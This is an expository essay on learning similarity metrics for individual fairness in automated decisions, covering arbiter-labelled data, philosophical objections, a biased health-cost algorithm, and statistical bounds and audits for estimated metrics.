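Researchers can measure how often arbiters agree, but agreement doesn't show that they are right. To confirm that a lender's decisions were fair, someone would have to compare the difference in each pair of applicants' chances of getting a loan with the true distance between the applicants, which is what the decisions were supposed to reveal. This circularity objection also applies to labels that state similarity directly, because checking that two applicants are comparable means knowing that the distance between them is close to 0.

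Evidence that labels are fair has to come from outside the labelled data, because any lender would pass a test based on its own decisions. If a lender gives every man a 90% chance of a loan and every woman a 20% chance, the smallest metric that fits those decisions puts each man 0.7 from each woman. An auditor who checks the lender against that metric will find no violation, because every gap is exactly as large as the metric allows.

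### Recognising fairness without a rule

The usual reply is that people can judge cases correctly without being able to state the rule they follow. Native speakers notice an ungrammatical sentence even if they could never write a grammar, and linguists work out the grammar from their judgments. Ilvento similarly treats fairness as a property "one can identify but not necessarily describe". In *Abstracting Fairness*, Dwork and colleagues also assume an expert who can tell whether a classifier is "truly fair". If such people exist, learning the metric from their labels is not circular, because they know some facts about similarity before anyone has written down the metric. The learner extends those facts to other pairs.

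Moral philosophers also rely on judgments about cases. Will Fleisher notes in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (2021) that they treat these intuitions as evidence that a theory must either accommodate or explain away. These intuitions have less authority than native speakers' judgments about grammar. A whole society can be wrong about who deserves equal treatment, but the speakers of a language can hardly all be wrong about its grammar, because grammar depends on how they speak.

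The reply therefore explains how someone could recognise fairness, but not how to find that person. Ilvento leaves the choice of arbiters to philosophy and public policy. She lists several open questions, including whether historically disadvantaged groups should choose some of the arbiters and whether candidates should have to pass a bias test. Whoever writes that test will need cases with known answers, so they will already need to know part of the metric.

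Even an ideal arbiter can only judge from the information available. In one of Ilvento's examples, a college applicant has spent a year away from school, and the file doesn't show whether the reason was illness or a suspension. Dwork and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that people's recorded attributes are enough for fair classification. When they are not, an honest and unbiased expert can still give a wrong label.

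### Equal treatment that is still unfair

Fleisher gives four arguments against treating individual fairness as the definition of fairness, or as the only test of it. The first is that a system can treat similar people similarly and still be unfair. In one of his examples, an admissions system rejects everyone, including applicants who would have done well. In another, the creators of a system that predicts reoffending raise everyone's risk score by the same large amount for no reason. The system satisfied individual fairness before the change and still does, because the differences between people's scores stay the same, but everyone has grounds for complaint.

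In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork and colleagues rely on the decision-maker's interests to pick a useful rule from among the fair ones. In practice, this deals with the case of a college rejecting everyone, since it would have no students. It helps less with inflated risk scores, because the people who inflate them may not suffer the consequences.

Fleisher also rejects the possible reply that these systems are unjust or harmful but not unfair. On John Rawls's influential view, justice is a kind of fairness, and if a rejected applicant called the treatment unfair, nobody would want to correct their choice of word.

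The meaning of a label depends on what the arbiter means by "fair". Suppose a system gives two defendants risk scores of 0.3 and 0.4, then adds 0.2 to both. An arbiter who uses the word in its ordinary sense might accept the original scores and reject the new ones. No metric is consistent with both answers, because the gap is 0.1 each time. A learner that treated the rejection as a fairness violation would conclude that the defendants are less than 0.1 apart under the metric, although the arbiter never objected to the gap. Researchers can avoid this by asking whether one person was treated too differently from the other, instead of whether the decisions were fair.

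The ordinary meaning of "fair" can also include decisions that treat similar people differently. Fleisher cites an argument by Johnson and Jordan that a strict rule of treating like cases alike would forbid sharp age limits, such as a minimum driving age. Many people accept these limits as fair. If a learning algorithm treated driving licences as fair decisions, it would put two teenagers born a day apart, one on each side of the limit, at distance 1.

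### Biases that arbiters share

Fleisher's second argument is that arbiters have systematic biases, which a larger panel doesn't average out. Ilvento's conditions exclude only explicit bias, but decades of psychological research suggest that people also have biases they are unaware of. Some researchers think these findings instead show prejudice that people are hiding. Fleisher replies that hidden prejudice would distort a metric just as much.

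One researcher knew of no work on individual fairness that explicitly considered implicit bias, but Ilvento's paper suggests a way to check for it. An arbiter first says whether a sensitive feature, such as race, should affect a particular judgment. If the answer is no, other arbiters get the same query with that feature hidden or changed. For example, an arbiter might say that race is irrelevant to a loan, then call a Black applicant and a white applicant dissimilar. If other arbiters see the same two files with both applicants described as white and call them similar, race may have influenced the original judgment.

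People can run this check without knowing the distance between the two applicants, as long as they agree that changing someone's race should not change it. A single changed answer is weak evidence of bias, because arbiters also disagree for other reasons, but a pattern over many queries would be good evidence.

The check misses some biases. Ilvento thinks it is probably impossible to remove every sign of race or gender from a file. A bias can also come from how arbiters weigh a feature that everyone considers relevant. If all the arbiters penalise gaps in employment too heavily, and women have more of these gaps, hiding the applicants' sex will not remove the bias.

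### Moral judgments that come before the metric

Fleisher's third argument is that nobody can build a similarity metric without first deciding what is fair to consider. He compares two universities that each train an admissions system on their own past decisions. At one, the system learns to prefer white applicants. Its predictions of success are accurate because racism on campus and in the job market holds Black students back. The other university adds points to Black applicants' SAT scores to allow for possible bias in the test and unequal access to preparation, so a white applicant with 1400 and a Black applicant with 1250 count as similar.

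Each system satisfies individual fairness under some metric that uses race. To accept one metric and reject the other, we have to judge when it is fair to use race, and the principle of treating similar people similarly doesn't help with that. Philosophers have long called the rule "treat like cases alike" empty for the same reason.

Fleisher thinks one promising reply is that a metric is useful for collecting moral judgments that people have already made. An arbiter may be sure about a few hundred pairs and have no time to consider the rest. A metric fitted to those judgments extends them to millions of pairs and helps identify decisions that conflict with them. This reply concedes that individual fairness doesn't define fairness, but learning a metric from labels doesn't require it to. The moral content comes from the labels, so it matters whose judgments they record, and the studies of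 raters found that people's judgments often conflict.

One response to the conflict is to encode only what people agree on. The methods of Mukherjee and colleagues allow this, because labellers can leave out any group or pair they disagree about. But leaving people out isn't neutral, because the metric still sets a distance between them. In the coaching example, FACE removes the effects of coaching from the metric only if the panel groups together applicants who had different amounts of it. If the panel can't agree on such groups, the college may go on rewarding coached applicants. Taking the smallest distance that any panel member would accept has the opposite effect, but it isn't neutral either, because it lets the members who consider coaching irrelevant decide.

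Another response is to publish the metric and keep revising it, as Dwork and colleagues proposed in *Fairness Through Awareness*. Ilvento expects people to settle objections to specific cases more easily than disputes about hypothetical cases or group statistics. She also suggests learning a separate submetric from each arbiter, so that organisers can add or remove arbiters without starting again.

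This kind of revision resembles reflective equilibrium, the philosophical method of adjusting principles and judgments about cases until they fit together. Nobody has to know the whole metric at the start, but the people a bad metric harms must be able to understand it and get it changed. Even if a matrix of weights on the 768 numbers that BERT produces were public, most applicants might not understand it.

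### Bridget and Claire

Fleisher's last argument would apply even to unbiased, fully informed arbiters. It concerns incommensurable values, which have no common scale for trading one against another. He argues that if similarity for some task depends on such values, no numerical metric can represent it.

His example is a university committee choosing between two applicants, Bridget and Claire. Both have a grade average of 3.8 and an SAT score of 1300. Bridget has volunteered for charity and Claire has won science competitions. The committee values both community and intellectual achievement, and can't decide. Claire then retakes the SAT and scores 1320. Everyone agrees that her application has improved, but the committee still can't choose between her and Bridget, which seems reasonable. If the two had been exactly tied before, the extra 20 points would have broken the tie.

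Fleisher applies this to distances by adding an ideal applicant, Alice, and measuring how far the others are from her. A stands for Alice, B for Bridget, C for Claire before the retake and C+ for Claire after it.

1. The committee can't decide between Bridget and Claire, so d(A, B) = d(A, C).
2. It still can't decide after the retake, so d(A, B) = d(A, C+).
3. The retake improved Claire's application, so d(A, C+) < d(A, C).

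The two equations imply that d(A, C+) = d(A, C), which contradicts the third statement. The argument doesn't use the triangle inequality, so it also applies to methods like that of Bechavod and colleagues, which allow distances that break it.

The argument's weak point is inferring that two distances are equal because the committee can't decide between them. Ilvento's more realistic arbiter can answer "too close to call" when two distances are close but unequal. Suppose Bridget is 0.30 from Alice, and Claire is 0.31 from Alice before the retake and 0.29 after it. An arbiter who notices a difference of 0.02 but not one of 0.01 would give all the committee's answers without contradiction.

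This works less well if the committee stays undecided over a wide range. Suppose it still can't choose after Claire's score rises to 1400, and the whole rise brings her 0.10 closer to Alice. Then some differences the committee finds too close to call must be at least 0.05. With an arbiter this imprecise, Ilvento's guarantee for new applicants no longer rules out overstating a distance by 0.40.

A better reply is that individual fairness doesn't need exact distances. It limits the gap between people's chances without ranking them, so the committee never has to put Bridget and Claire on one scale of merit. If any distance between them from 0.1 to 0.3 would be defensible, the college can use the smallest, 0.1, and the gap between their chances will be fair on every defensible view. This extends the idea of a submetric to cases with a range of acceptable distances instead of a single true one.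 But wide ranges make the metric very strict. If a distance of 0 is also defensible, Bridget and Claire must get the same chance.

If the committee's members have to answer triplet queries and split evenly between Bridget and Claire, both before and after the retake, the Bradley–Terry model implies that Alice is equally far from Bridget, from Claire before the retake, and from Claire after it. This contradicts everyone's judgement that the retake brought Claire closer to Alice. A "can't say" option would record the committee's view more accurately.

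Fleisher also considers replacing the numbers with a partial ranking of who is more similar to whom. He notes that this would constrain decisions less, because a ranking doesn't show how large any difference is.

### Relevant traits and recorded features

Researchers can avoid arbiters by taking labels from existing records, such as past decisions or later outcomes. But if past decisions contain an unfair gap, a metric learned from them will permit the same gap in future.

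The bias in other records is less obvious. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) distinguishes the traits that ought to determine a decision from the features that someone has observed. A college may care about grit but have only survey results. A parole board may want to know a prisoner's propensity to commit crime but have a family history of crime instead. The true metric measures distance between people's traits, but an algorithm that learns from records has only the features.

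To get from features to traits, Friedler and colleagues argue, one has to assume something about how they are related. They describe two common assumptions:

- "What you see is what you get": the distance between two people's features is always close to the distance between their traits, say within 0.01.
- "We're all equal": different groups have almost the same distribution of the relevant traits, so a large difference between the groups' recorded features comes from the way those features arose.

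The choice of assumption can change which applicants the metric treats as similar. Suppose one group of applicants averages 1300 on a test and another averages 1200. On the first assumption, an applicant from the first group who scored 1300 and one from the second who scored 1200 are 100 points apart. On the second assumption, a college might add 100 points to every score in the lower-scoring group, which makes these two applicants identical. We can't tell from the test results which assumption is right, but outside research sometimes helps. Friedler and colleagues cite evidence that verbal questions on the SAT work differently for African-American test-takers, which casts doubt on taking those scores at face value.

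The same uncertainty limits Fleisher's main remedy for biased arbiters, which is to check group statistics as well. Biases that are hard to see in any one pair may show up in overall approval rates. But a difference in approval rates suggests biased labels only if we have reason to think the groups are alike in the relevant traits.

Outcomes are also imperfect measures of what matters. *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) describes a version of the model that separates creditworthiness from loan default, and success in college from grades. A researcher who labels two borrowers as similar because both defaulted may be treating someone who was careless with money like someone who lost a job through discrimination.

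### Health cost as a label for health need

A well-documented example of a biased outcome label comes from US health care. Hospitals and insurers use commercial algorithms to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help from nurses and doctors. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used algorithm, using data from 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm didn't use race. It was meant to identify patients by their health needs, but its developers had trained it to predict what each patient would cost.

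By that measure it looked unbiased. Black and white patients with the same risk score went on to have roughly the same costs, $5,147 and $4,995 a year at the median score. But Black patients were sicker. At the score where the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for this gap in costs, including poverty, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

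A simulation replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A similarity metric based on cost would have the same fault, and its errors would favour white patients. Suppose an analyst sets the distance between two patients to the difference in their yearly costs divided by $10,000. A Black patient and an equally ill white patient whose costs differ by $1,801 are then 0.18 apart, so the programme may give the white patient a chance of help up to 18 percentage points higher. A Black patient and a white patient with equal costs are at distance 0 and must get the same chance, even though the Black patient is probably sicker.

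Doctors' decisions would not have been much better as labels. Doctors had additional information about many of the patients and could recommend them for the programme. Of enrolled patients, 19.2% were Black. The share would have been 18.3% with random selection among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if those with the worst predicted health at each score had been chosen. Administrative factors also affected enrolment, so the doctors may not have been responsible for all of this difference.

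Changing the label helped much more. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer replaced future cost with an index combining predicted cost and predicted health, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

### Evidence from outside the labels

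Obermeyer and colleagues showed that cost was a biased label without a metric, using measures of health that didn't come from spending, such as blood pressure, blood sugar and diagnoses. These measures have faults too. A condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, so patients with poor access to care may look healthier than they are. Here that would mean the true difference in health was even larger, so it doesn't weaken the finding.

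A recorded feature should reflect the underlying trait in the same way in every group, a requirement that *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) calls measurement invariance. Researchers can test for it by comparing the feature with another measure of the same trait, but only if the two don't share a bias. At the first of Fleisher's universities, admissions scores and later success would agree closely because racism affected both.

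Researchers can test arbiters in a similar way, using pairs whose answers they already trust. Some could be two copies of one file that differ only in the applicant's race, for a task where everyone accepts that race is irrelevant. Others could be ones on which people with very different views agree. An arbiter who would wrongly separate at least 5% of such pairs has less than a 5% chance of getting all of 59 randomly chosen pairs right, since 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048.

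This partly answers the circularity objection. People can find out that labels are unfair without knowing the whole metric, but every check relies on some fact about similarity that people already accept. The checks are also better at detecting unfair labels than at confirming fair ones, because the pairs with trusted answers are mostly easy. An arbiter could judge all 59 of them correctly and still be wrong about harder pairs, including many of those for which a lender would most want a metric.

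## Does fairness under an estimated metric carry over to the true one?

A predictor that is fair under a submetric is also fair under the true metric, because a submetric never overstates a distance. This is not guaranteed for most estimated metrics. The matrix that Olson and colleagues fit to triplet answers can overstate or understate distances, and even Ilvento's method may overstate a few distances between new applicants. A lender who trusts such an estimate will treat some pairs unfairly without knowing it. To work out how many, we need a definition of fairness that tolerates some violations.

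### Approximate metric-fairness

Rothblum and Yona supplied one. Pick two people at random from the population. A predictor h is approximately metric-fair if

Pr[ |h(x) − h(x')| > d(x, x') + γ ] ≤ β.

At most a fraction β of pairs may break the fairness inequality by more than γ. When β and γ are both 0, this is the original requirement.

They relaxed the requirement because perfect fairness on a sample is weak evidence of perfect fairness in the population. A sample may contain nobody from a very small group, and a predictor that discriminates against that group will then look perfectly fair. Approximate fairness does carry over from the sample to the population, provided the metric is known. A predictor that meets the definition with β and γ on a large enough random sample will, with high probability, meet it on the whole population with slightly larger values of both. The sample has to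 be larger if the lender chooses from a more flexible class of predictors, because such a class is more likely to contain one that looks fair on the sample by chance.

Pairs that share a person are not independent, so Rothblum and Yona put each person in only one pair, which means a sample of 1,000 people gives 500 pairs. The constants in their proof are also large. Guaranteeing with 95% confidence that β and γ each increase by at most 0.05 takes about a billion people, even before allowing for the flexibility of the class. That bound covers every predictor in the class at once. Checking one finished predictor on fresh people takes far fewer. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 600 pairs are enough to estimate β to within 0.05.

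The definition does not guarantee fair treatment for any single person, but it limits how many people can be treated unfairly in a large share of their comparisons, because the total number of violations is capped. If β is 0.03, at most 6% of people can be disadvantaged by a violation in more than half of their comparisons, and at most 30% in more than a tenth.

### Adding the error in the metric

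The theorem needs a metric that is fixed before anyone draws the sample. An estimated metric d' qualifies if it comes from separate data, so fairness under d' carries over from the sample to the population. That leaves the step from d' to the true metric d*. Suppose that

- d' overstates the true distance by more than α on at most a share ε of pairs, and
- h breaks the inequality under d' by more than γ on at most a share β of pairs.

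For any pair in neither set,

|h(x) − h(x')| ≤ d'(x, x') + γ ≤ d*(x, x') + α + γ.

So h violates the fairness constraint under the true metric by more than α + γ on at most a fraction β + ε of pairs.

With β = 0.02 and ε = 0.01, the total is 3% of pairs, which is enough to allow unfair treatment of every member of a small group. If 150 of 10,000 applicants belong to some group, pairs of a member and a non-member make up 2.96% of all pairs. The bank could refuse all 150 and give the other 9,850 a 50% chance of approval without exceeding the limit, even if the true distance between any two applicants is 0. Every one of those mixed pairs would then violate fairness. Even a predictor that was perfectly fair under the estimated metric (β = 0) could treat a group of 50 this way.

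A lender looks for the most profitable predictor the metric allows, so its choice is likely to exploit the metric's errors. Where the metric overstates a distance, it allows too large a difference in treatment. In the earlier example with Ana, Ben and Chloe, the bank used all of the overstated distance of 0.60.

The same reasoning works for averages. A pair's excess is the amount by which its gap exceeds its distance. Rothblum and Yona's efficient algorithms limit the average excess because this is easier to optimise than the number of violations. A pair's excess under d* is at most its excess under d' plus the amount by which d' overstates the distance. If the excess under d' averages 0.001 and the overstatement averages 0.002, the average excess under d* is at most 0.003, so no more than 6% of pairs can have an excess above 0.05 under d*.

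### Similar people bear the largest errors

As noted earlier, a small error in a Mahalanobis matrix can separate two people who should be at distance 0. If the error ‖K' − K*‖ is η, and the straight-line distance between their features is ‖x − x'‖, their estimated distance can be as large as

√η · ‖x − x'‖.

With η = 0.01 and features that differ by 5, this is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so the lender may give one applicant a 90% chance of a loan and the other a 40% chance.

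The same error matters less for people who are further apart under the true metric. It can turn a true distance of 0.5 into 0.71, and a true distance of 1 into 1.12. The second change has no effect, because chances can't differ by more than 1. A feature difference of 5 isn't unusual. Olson and colleagues used 20 features with a standard deviation of 1 in their tests on real records, which puts two random people about 6.3 apart.

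Because of the square root, the worst error for identical people also shrinks more slowly than the matrix error as triplet answers are added. With Olson and colleagues' method, halving the matrix error takes about eight times as many answers, while halving the worst error takes 64 times as many.

If the lender knew η, they could safely correct the estimate by subtracting η‖x − x'‖², the most by which a squared distance can be wrong, from each squared distance, replacing negative results with 0, and taking the square root. The result would be a submetric, but the correction is severe. In the example, even if the estimate had been exactly right, any two people with a true distance of 0.5 or less and features 5 apart would end up at distance 0. Olson and colleagues' theorem also doesn't give the value of η.

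### Classifiers trained on an estimated metric

Olson and colleagues ran experiments on nine artificial datasets and five real ones. For each, they estimated the metric, used Yurochkin and Sun's SenSeI method to train a neural network to be fair under the estimate, and then measured the network's fairness under both the estimated and the true metric.

The main measure is a score written ζ, which other researchers proposed in 2021. Computing it involves searching, for each person, for an altered version who is close to the original under the metric but for whom the network's prediction is worse. The score is the average ratio of the error on the altered version to the error on the original. A score of 1.10 means that changes which should hardly matter raise the error by 10% on average. A fair network should not score much above 1.

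In the five settings in the main text, the scores under the estimated and true metrics differed by between 0.14% and 0.60%. Of the nine additional settings in the appendix, only one shows a larger difference. When the task was to predict violent crime in US communities, the network scored 1.11 under the estimated metric and 1.18 under the true one. That is a difference of 6.2%, but the amount above 1 is two-thirds larger under the true metric.

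The appendix also reports a harsher measure, the largest ratio of the gap in predictions to the distance, over all pairs.

| Dataset | ζ, estimated | ζ, true | Worst ratio, estimated | Worst ratio, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 0.9999 | 0.9980 | 7.4 | 6.4 |
| Credit-card default | 0.9982 | 1.0028 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| Diabetes | 1.0009 | 0.9995 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Community crime | 1.1096 | 1.1829 | 6.2 | 5.9 |
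| Artificial, correlated features | 0.9986 | 1.0017 | 13.6 | 26.1 |

The fairness inequality requires the worst ratio to be at most 1. The scale of these metrics is arbitrary, so the absolute values mean little, but an auditor would want the two columns to agree, and they differ by 1% to 160%. For credit-card default, the estimated metric shows a violation where the true metric shows none. In the last row, the estimate understates the worst violation by half. It understates the worst ratio in six of the 14 settings.

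Olson and colleagues attribute this to the instability of a maximum and to the distance being in the denominator, where a small error can change the ratio a lot. They therefore prefer ζ. But the unstable pairs are those with small distances, which are exactly the pairs where the square-root calculation predicts problems.

Close agreement on ζ is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a network that gave everyone the same prediction would score exactly 1 under any metric, and 13 of the 14 networks scored within 1.5% of 1. The results don't include the networks' accuracy or their scores under a deliberately wrong metric, so we can't tell how well ζ would detect a bad estimate. Since the true metrics were randomly generated and the triplet answers were simulated, the experiment shows only that fairness carries over, on average, when every assumption holds.

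### How much the verdict depends on the metric

Other experiments apply several plausible metrics to the same kind of decision. Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)*, trained software agents in two simulations, one of hiring for a team of 100 and one of choosing which card payments to check for fraud. Both agents aimed for good performance and equal rates of treatment across groups. The researchers then measured the individual fairness of the results with three distance formulas, none of which used sensitive features.

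The choice of formula made little difference in hiring, but in fraud detection the Bray–Curtis distance, which divides the total difference between two people's features by the sum of those features, gave a very different result from the other two formulas. Cimpean and colleagues conclude that policymakers need to choose the metric with care.

Some of that disagreement may come from how the formulas and the fairness measure are defined. As printed, the other two formulas are identical, which would explain why they agree. The paper also rescales them so that identical people get a value of 1 and very different people a value near 0, which is the reverse of Bray–Curtis. The fairness measure averages distance minus gap over all pairs, so a pair whose distance exceeds its gap can offset a violation in another pair. The experiment shows that measured fairness can depend heavily on the formula,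 but it doesn't isolate the effect of different views about who is similar.

The consistency score is a common alternative. Like Zhao and Ng's local score, it compares each person's prediction with an average, in this case the average for their nearest neighbours. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) relays Waller and colleagues' (2025) concerns that the averaging may hide unfairness to individuals and that the score is sensitive to the underlying metric.

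Maity (2026), in *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits*, worked out when such an audit is stable. Noise, missing values or rescaling can move people in feature space and change who counts as a neighbour, even though the predictor stays the same. If nobody moves by more than t, the distance between two people changes by at most 2t. A person's neighbours are therefore certain to stay the same if the nearest non-neighbour was originally more than 4t further away than the furthest neighbour. When t is 0.05, that margin has to exceed 0.2. In an audit with ten neighbours, each one that changes can move the person's score by up to 0.1.

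Maity tested this with logistic regression on three standard datasets. Neighbourhoods in the COMPAS records changed much more than those in the census or bank-marketing data, because people just inside and just outside a neighbourhood were at nearly the same distance from its centre. Most studies of human fairness judgments about defendants also use COMPAS records, so a small error in a metric learned from those judgments could noticeably change an audit's result.

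### Where the errors collect

An estimated metric can have a low error rate overall but a high one for a particular kind of pair. Pairs from different groups are the obvious risk, since Dwork and colleagues expected distances between groups to need the most expert knowledge. If a minority makes up 2% of applicants, only 3.9% of all pairs consist of a minority and a majority applicant. An estimate that overstates 1% of all distances could therefore overstate about a quarter of the distances between the two groups. The labels may also contain no direct evidence about such distances. Shah's annotators, for example, compared Black defendants only with other Black defendants and white defendants only with other white defendants.

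Small groups also have fewer close matches. When Cimpean and colleagues varied the make-up of the applicant pool, in one case by cutting the share of foreign women from 19% to 5%, the consistency score changed more than any other measure. They suggest that people in a minority have nearest neighbours who are less like them.

Missing features cause errors in both directions. If the records leave out something that distinguishes two applicants, such as a large debt, the estimate will put them too close together, which is safe. If the records leave out something that excuses a difference, the estimate will put them too far apart. For example, an applicant whose income fell during parental leave may be equivalent to a colleague with a higher income, but a metric based only on income will allow the bank to treat them differently. More labels on the same features can't correct this for each individual,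 because those features don't distinguish that applicant from someone whose income fell for another reason.

The metric's errors can also grow over time, even if nobody's standards change, because the shares ε and β refer to pairs from the population that supplied the data. Suppose a group makes up 0.5% of applicants, and the metric is wrong about every pair that includes one of its members. Those are about 1% of all pairs. If the group grows to 1.5% of applicants, the same metric is wrong about 3% of pairs. The period over which fairness is measured also matters. Cimpean and colleagues measured fairness over a sliding window of recent decisions and found that, in fraud detection, the length of the window strongly affected which combinations of performance and fairness the agent reached.

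Applicants may also change their records in response to the metric. Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Independent Manipulation* that individual fairness gives people a reason to imitate accepted applicants, because people with similar records can expect similar decisions. They train classifiers on simulated data in which people have already done this, and report that similar people are then treated more consistently. Under an estimated metric, imitation can harm applicants who don't do it. If two applicants are equally creditworthy but only one inflates their stated income, the metric places them further apart and so allows the bank to treat them differently. Publishing the metric, as Dwork and colleagues wanted, would make imitation easier.

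### Auditing an estimated metric

Nobody has to know the whole true metric to test an estimate. The bound above depends on ε, the share of pairs whose distance the estimate overstates by more than α, and an auditor can measure that share with judged pairs that played no part in fitting the metric:

1. Draw people at random from the current applicants and match them up, so that each person appears in one pair.
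2. Compute d' − α for each pair. If the result is 0 or less, the estimate can't have overstated the distance by more than α, and the pair passes.
3. For every other pair, ask arbiters whether it would be unfair for the two people's chances to differ by d' − α. If they say yes, the true distance is smaller than that, so the estimate overstates it by more than α.
4. Count the failures, separately for each kind of pair.

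The arbiters never have to state a distance. They judge hypothetical gaps, so nobody has to suffer an unfair decision first. If 299 random pairs all pass, the auditor can be 95% confident that ε is below 1%. If five of 1,000 random pairs fail, the upper limit at the same confidence is about 1.05%.

Checking each kind of pair separately takes more judgments. Ten groups give 55 kinds of pair, counting pairs within a group, so 299 judgments of each kind add up to 16,445. Random sampling also wastes effort on pairs of people who are obviously different. Auditors would learn more from pairs that look alike apart from a feature the arbiters consider irrelevant, though the failure rate among those pairs would not estimate ε for the whole population.

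The arbiters' errors limit how precise the test can be. If they wrongly object to 5% of acceptable gaps, a perfect metric will appear to fail about 5% of the time, and testing more pairs won't confirm an ε of 1%. In Shah's survey, people also disagreed by several percentage points about how large a gap is acceptable, so a result for a very small α would depend on who was on the panel. An audit by people who share the original labellers' prejudices will miss the errors those prejudices caused.

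When a metric fails, the auditor can use the same pairs to repair it. Suppose arbiters state the largest acceptable gap for each of 299 random pairs, and the worst overstatement among them is 0.12. Subtracting 0.12 from every distance, and replacing negative results with 0, leaves at most 1% of pairs overstated, with 95% confidence. But any two people within 0.12 of each other under the old estimate must now be treated identically, and Ilvento notes that in many settings treating dissimilar people differently may matter just as much as treating similar people alike.

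An audit that finds no violations can still miss unfair treatment of a small group. Members of a group that makes up 0.5% of applicants would appear in only about three of 299 random pairs. Complaints can reveal some of the errors the audit misses. A rejected applicant who persuades an arbiter that they are similar to an accepted one has found an error that the random sample would probably have missed. In *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025) propose a way of comparing imperfectly fair classifiers that keeps the evidence of harm to each individual, so that the person can seek a remedy.
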